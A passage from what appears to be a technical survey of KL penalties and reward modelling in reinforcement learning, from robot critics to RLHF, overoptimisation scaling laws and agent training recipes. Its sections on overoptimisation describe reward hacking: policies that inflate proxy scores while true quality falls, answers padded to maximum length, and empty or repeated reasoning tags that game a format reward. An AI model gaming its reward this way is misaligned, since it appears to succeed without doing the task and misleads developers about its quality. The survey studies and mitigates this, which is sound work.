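In the earlier example, a scorer learned from short answers to add one point per 100 words. Suppose raters now compare answers of 400 and 2,000 words from the current policy and prefer the shorter one 90% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the shorter answer should score ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher, but the old scorer rates it 16 points lower. A scorer that is linear in length cannot fit both sets of comparisons, so its new slope will depend on how many of each it is trained on. The developer needs a more flexible scorer or more weight on recent comparisons.

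Each refit can change the scale of the scores, and therefore the effect of a given β, so the developer should check the KL divergence again after every round.

Without new labels, a developer can reweight the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes this approach. Reweighting works only where the old data overlaps with the new outputs. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size, usually measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12. If the old data contains no 2,000-word answers, developers can't learn what people think of such answers by reweighting it.

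The adaptive reward model in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) is the most direct evidence for updating, but the reward's accuracy held steady in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which suggests that retraining isn't always necessary. A few dozen fresh judgements on high-scoring outputs can show whether a full round of labelling is worth the cost.

### Penalising uncertainty directly

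An uncertainty penalty lets the policy take even rare actions wherever the component seems reliable. Like MOPO, Feng and colleagues' method subtracts λ · u from the predicted reward at each simulated step, but here u is the standard deviation of five value networks' estimates. It also subtracts a similar penalty from the final value. As the networks learn from new attempts, they should agree more and the penalty should shrink without a schedule, whereas a frozen ensemble's disagreement about a given action never changes.

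Some penalty was almost always better than none in their tests, both before and during practice. A large penalty, such as λ = 20, sometimes held back learning. The best λ differed between tasks, but because the penalty acts only during planning, a developer can change λ without retraining the model.

The main weakness is that ensemble members can be wrong together. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation ρ. For N members,

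typical disagreement = σ · √(1 − ρ)

typical error of their average = σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N )

With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.9 and N = 5 members, the disagreement is about 0.06 and the error of the average is about 0.19. Raising N to 100 leaves both almost unchanged.

Correlated errors have several causes. Ensemble members usually train on the same recordings, so they lack the same information, and networks of the same design tend to generalize in similar ways where data is missing. RLPD's ten critics also learn from a common target, so an error in that target affects all of them. Feng and colleagues' value networks share one image encoder and one dynamics model. If that model wrongly predicts that a can will stick to the gripper, all five networks evaluate the same incorrect predicted state and may all assign it a very high value.

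Using different training subsets and separate encoders can make the ensemble members' errors less correlated, but it takes more computation and can't supply missing data. An uncertainty penalty is most useful when the component keeps learning or when the members have been shown to disagree on inputs where they are wrong. A developer can check the second condition by comparing disagreement with measured error on a few new attempts. If the two are unrelated, a KL penalty is safer.

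### Choosing a method

The table applies when the policy's new attempts are available for training. For a critic or dynamics model, "new labels" means the observed rewards and next states. For a reward model, it means new human comparisons.

| Part | Old data | New labels | Pretrained policy | Methods the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | kept | yes | worse than the recordings | RLPD's equal replay |
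| Critic | kept | yes | good, from broad recordings | Cal-QL with replay, or OPT's extra critic |
| Critic | kept | yes | good, cloned from a few successes | a new critic with replay, ideally after varied warm-up attempts |
| Critic | gone | yes | useful, and failures are cheap | WSRL |
| Critic | gone | yes | good, and failures are costly | an annealed KL penalty while the critic keeps learning |
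| Dynamics model | kept | yes | sometimes succeeds | updates on equal parts of old and new data, with an uncertainty penalty |
| Critic or dynamics model | either | yes, but no successes | almost never succeeds | new demonstrations before further practice |
| Reward model | kept | yes | any | refitting on old and new comparisons |
| Reward model | kept | no | any | reweighting or adaptation to current outputs, with a KL penalty |
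| Any | gone | no | good | a KL penalty with a positive lower limit on β |

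## How well the penalty works in language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The reference is usually the same model after training on example answers but before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a fixed reward model scores the finished answer. For each token, the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.05, the total is 10 nats, and at β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.2 points of reward.

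Developers use the penalty for several reasons at once. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) mentions stable results, fluent text and less reward hacking. Evidence that the penalty achieves one of these purposes doesn't show that it achieves another, because each needs a different measurement.

| Purpose | What can happen without a penalty | What to measure |
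|---|---|---|
| Preventing exploitation | The score rises while the answers get worse | Quality, from a judge that training does not use |
| Preventing forgetting | The model loses abilities that the new reward does not test | Performance on older tasks |
| Stabilising optimisation | Training suddenly collapses | Reward and output format over several runs |

### From dialogue systems to InstructGPT

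Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, traces the penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who applied it to sequence-generating models in 2017 and to dialogue systems in 2020. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used it to train language models on human preferences. They held the measured divergence D near a target δ, as the target rule described earlier does, but changed β by a percentage each time:

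β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (D − δ)/δ, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, e would be 0.5, so the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Developers later returned to small fixed values of β.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used human ratings to compare fixed values of the penalty coefficient β. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training, which Lambert explains as a remedy for lower scores on public language benchmarks, so the penalty alone had apparently not prevented forgetting.

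### Overoptimisation curves

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring quality at every stage of many training runs, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those choices. The researchers trained a policy against a proxy, scored its answers with the gold model, and treated those scores as the true quality.

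The proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

R is the gain over the initial policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b, which the paper calls α and β, depend on the reward model, and neither is the KL coefficient. The formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

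With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, a divergence of 9 nats gives d = 3 and a gain of 3 · (1 − 0.4 · 1.10), or about 1.68. The gain peaks at 1.79 at about 20 nats, then falls to 0.79 at 100 nats, where d is 10. By 148 nats the policy is no better than it was before training. With this formula, the gain always disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, while a hardly changed. In the example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a KL budget that suits one reward model may be far too strict or too loose for another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a similar pattern with β. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, but a 70-billion-parameter one tolerated smaller values.

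The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proxy error. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any increase in score that is real is

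Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

When the variances are equal, half of the increase is real. Such noise slows progress but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the same problem that affects a fixed critic.

In one of the paper's examples of best-of-n sampling, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it chose a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it chose a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and the answer chosen for a single question can get worse and then better as n grows.

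For best-of-n sampling, the formula is R(d) = d · (a − b · d), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats, which corresponds to n = 60,000. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimisation than best-of-n sampling, so a KL budget from one training method doesn't carry over to another.

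### The penalty compared with early stopping

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were no better. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped at that divergence.

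The penalised objective helps explain this result. It favours the policy with the highest proxy score for a given divergence. If the proxy overrates some answers, a more efficient search for high scores also finds those answers more efficiently.

The penalty can still be useful because it lets a run settle near a chosen divergence, so the developer doesn't need to stop it at the right moment. But the developer must know which divergence to aim for, which requires some measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They mostly used the default settings of PPO, whose limit on each update also slows the growth of the divergence. They did not know why that indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

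The gold model may also miss some failures. The proxies were trained on its choices and had the same kind of architecture, so an answer that both overrate would count as an improvement, even though human judges might disagree.

### What later studies found

The same rise and fall appears in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

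In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), several direct alignment algorithms performed best after only 30% to 40% of the training data, then got worse as they diverged further from the reference model. The paper's method, IS-DPO, stayed much closer to the reference and avoided most of this decline. The paper compares the effect of its penalty to early stopping, as Gao and colleagues had done.

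A penalty can also limit a known exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from ordinary PPO grew almost to the maximum length, while PPO with a KL penalty gave shorter ones. This result fits the earlier example of a scorer that overrates long answers, although shorter answers aren't necessarily better.

Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and that more data helped, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the average gain is at most

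σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 2.6 nats and a gain of at most 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons the figures are 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. The dataset is 500 times larger, but the maximum gain has not even doubled. A KL budget beyond the supported one can't raise this maximum, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

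Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew roughly with √(ln M) as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when simulated noise made about a third of the labels wrong. They selected or reweighted answers from the initial model and did not train a policy, so the formula still needs testing under reinforcement learning and with human judgements.

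A weaker penalty can also be better throughout the range that researchers test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried five values of β with an online version of DPO. Gold quality, measured as an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons, was highest at the smallest value:

| β | Highest gold rating | Smoothed KL reading at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 357 | 0.061 |
| 0.002 | 1,122 | 0.887 |

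These runs may not have gone far enough to reach a peak. Smoothing makes the KL readings imprecise, and the paper does not claim to have found a safe limit. The result shows that β = 0.1 was too strong for this reward model and training method, but it does not show that a penalty was unnecessary.

### Rewards that a program checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, either by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code. It uses no learned scorer whose errors the policy can exploit, so the main reason for staying near the reference is weaker. The penalty still requires the training program to keep a second model and compute its probabilities for every answer.

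Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty in DAPO, their 2025 method, and others did the same. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give efficiency as the usual reason and say that removing the penalty often helps in such training. Lambert gives an example in which OLMo-2-7B was trained without the penalty (β = 0) for about a million attempts. The reward kept rising while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. Shah and colleagues' results on mathematics problems with checked answers also support removing the penalty.

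But a checking program may measure only part of what the developer wants. *GUI-Libra* trains models that operate phones and websites from screenshots. For each recorded screen, the policy proposes eight actions, and a program compares them with the one action that a person took. High rewards are reliable in this setting, but the program can give a low reward to an action that would have worked. For example, if the person opened an app from the menu and the policy finds it with the search box, the policy gets no credit for its action.

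Yang and colleagues analyse when success on recorded screens predicts success on a live device. Let M be the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and let η be its average probability of choosing a valid action that the person did not take. For a task of H steps, they prove that the live success rate is at least

1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

C is the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches a screen to how often that screen appears in the recordings. With H = 10, M = 0.9, η = 0.05 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees that the policy succeeds at least half the time. With C = 2, the guaranteed success rate falls to zero. The theorem assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action and that the policy reaches only screens that appear in the recordings.

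A KL limit restricts how far C and η can grow, so M remains a better guide to live success. But the limit on C is too loose to be a guarantee. If the policy stays within 0.02 nats of the reference on every screen, and the data contains 1,000 equally common screens, C can still grow by 2,000 on a ten-step task. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a penalty helps, though the theorem explains why it might.

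In the experiments, training rewards were almost the same with and without the penalty, but without it, performance on both recorded and live tests got worse during training, and the policy's entropy fell. The table gives success rates in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model on the recorded tests (AndroidControl tasks with high-level instructions) and the live tests (from AndroidWorld).

| β | Recorded steps, one try | Recorded steps, four tries | Live tasks |
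|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

On live tasks, a very small penalty worked best and larger ones gave no benefit. All the live success rates are multiples of 1/115, so the modest advantage of β = 0.001 over β = 0 is probably four tasks. A second comparison, with a simpler form of training before reinforcement learning, showed the same advantage.

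Yang and colleagues also compared recorded and live scores across checkpoints from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. The reported significance levels imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. Even if the checkpoints were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and those from the same run are not. The result is promising for developers who can't run many live tests, but it needs replication.

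Their method also addresses the faulty reward more directly. It reduces the effect of low rewards when few of the eight proposed actions match the recorded one, since the actions that don't match may well be valid too. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate in live tests from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks.

### Collapse without a penalty

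In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as which object is closest to a stool. A program checked the answers and, in some runs, also rewarded following a required format. Training collapsed without a KL penalty (β = 0) but remained stable with a small one (β = 0.0001).

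At that strength, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by only 0.001 points, while the format reward alone is worth 1 point, so it is surprising that the penalty had any effect. One possible explanation is that the researchers used the k3 estimator, which grows very quickly as a token becomes less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the policy samples a token that is 10,000 times less likely under it than under the reference, k3 is almost 10,000 and the penalty is about 1. Liao and colleagues suggest instead that the type of task may be responsible. Their evidence for the collapse is one pair of reward curves, so chance could also have contributed.

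Even where training was stable, the policy exploited the format reward. Some answers contained the required reasoning tags with no text between them. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers repeated the tags. A penalty of this size may therefore stabilise training without preventing exploitation, and a program that checks only the format is as easy to exploit as a poor reward model.

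A developer who needs the stability but wants the policy to keep improving can periodically reset the reference to a recent checkpoint. As with any moving reference, the total drift can then become large, so resets are better suited to training with a reliable checker than with a fixed reward model.

### Divergence and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, examines what a model forgets when it learns a new task. As Lambert describes it, the paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The researchers then measured the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on inputs from the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation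 in forgetting.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones. To find the cause, they separated the effects of these two features. Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad answers had no visible effect.

The earlier grasp example shows why training a model on its own samples keeps it close to where it started. Suppose only the side and rim grasps work on a new task, and the reference uses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. One simple training method samples grasps from the policy, keeps the successes and imitates them. The resulting policy uses the side grasp two thirds of the time and the rim grasp one third. Its divergence from the reference is 1.20 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If an instructor's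 demonstrations contain only the rim grasp, a policy that imitates them also always succeeds, but its divergence is 2.30 nats.

Lambert also cites a study by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate with directions such as "north" and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

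Neither result shows that adding a KL penalty reduces forgetting. Both compare two kinds of training, and reinforcement learning has this advantage even without a penalty. A strong correlation between divergence and forgetting also doesn't show that reducing divergence by other means would preserve the same abilities. A penalty controls the policy's behaviour only on the prompts used in training, so a model could stay close to its reference on mathematics problems and still get worse at translation. InstructGPT addressed that problem more directly by also training the model on pretraining text.

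Developers can still use the link between divergence and forgetting for monitoring. If the link holds for their own model, a sudden rise in divergence on the new task is an early reason to test older abilities. Computing the divergence is usually faster than running those tests.

### Practice in 2026

Several recent recipes for training tool-using models do not penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for terminal agents, also sets the penalty coefficient β to 0. Lambert and the other TMax researchers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The training software open-instruct, however, still has a fixed β of 0.05.

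For these agents, the more urgent problem is often a mismatch between the policy that generates the samples and the policy that learns from them. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the training program may update the model in the meantime. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even when both use the same weights. These differences add up over a long attempt. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10.

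The usual remedy in PPO and GRPO is to clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token. This ratio can be misleading for rare tokens:

| Probability when sampled | Probability in the policy being trained | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

The first change has the more extreme ratio but hardly affects what the model writes, while the second alters its behaviour in almost a third of cases. DPPO (2026), by Qi and colleagues, therefore measures how much probability has moved between the sampled token and all the others, and ignores tokens where this amount is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also exclude tokens on which the two policies differ too much, but measure the difference in other ways.

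These limits only stabilise optimisation. Like the update limits described earlier, they do not restrict total drift from the original reference. This is acceptable when a reliable program checks the result. If a fixed reward model supplies the score, the developer still needs to limit total drift, either with a KL penalty or by stopping early, and needs fresh judgements of quality to decide where to set that limit.
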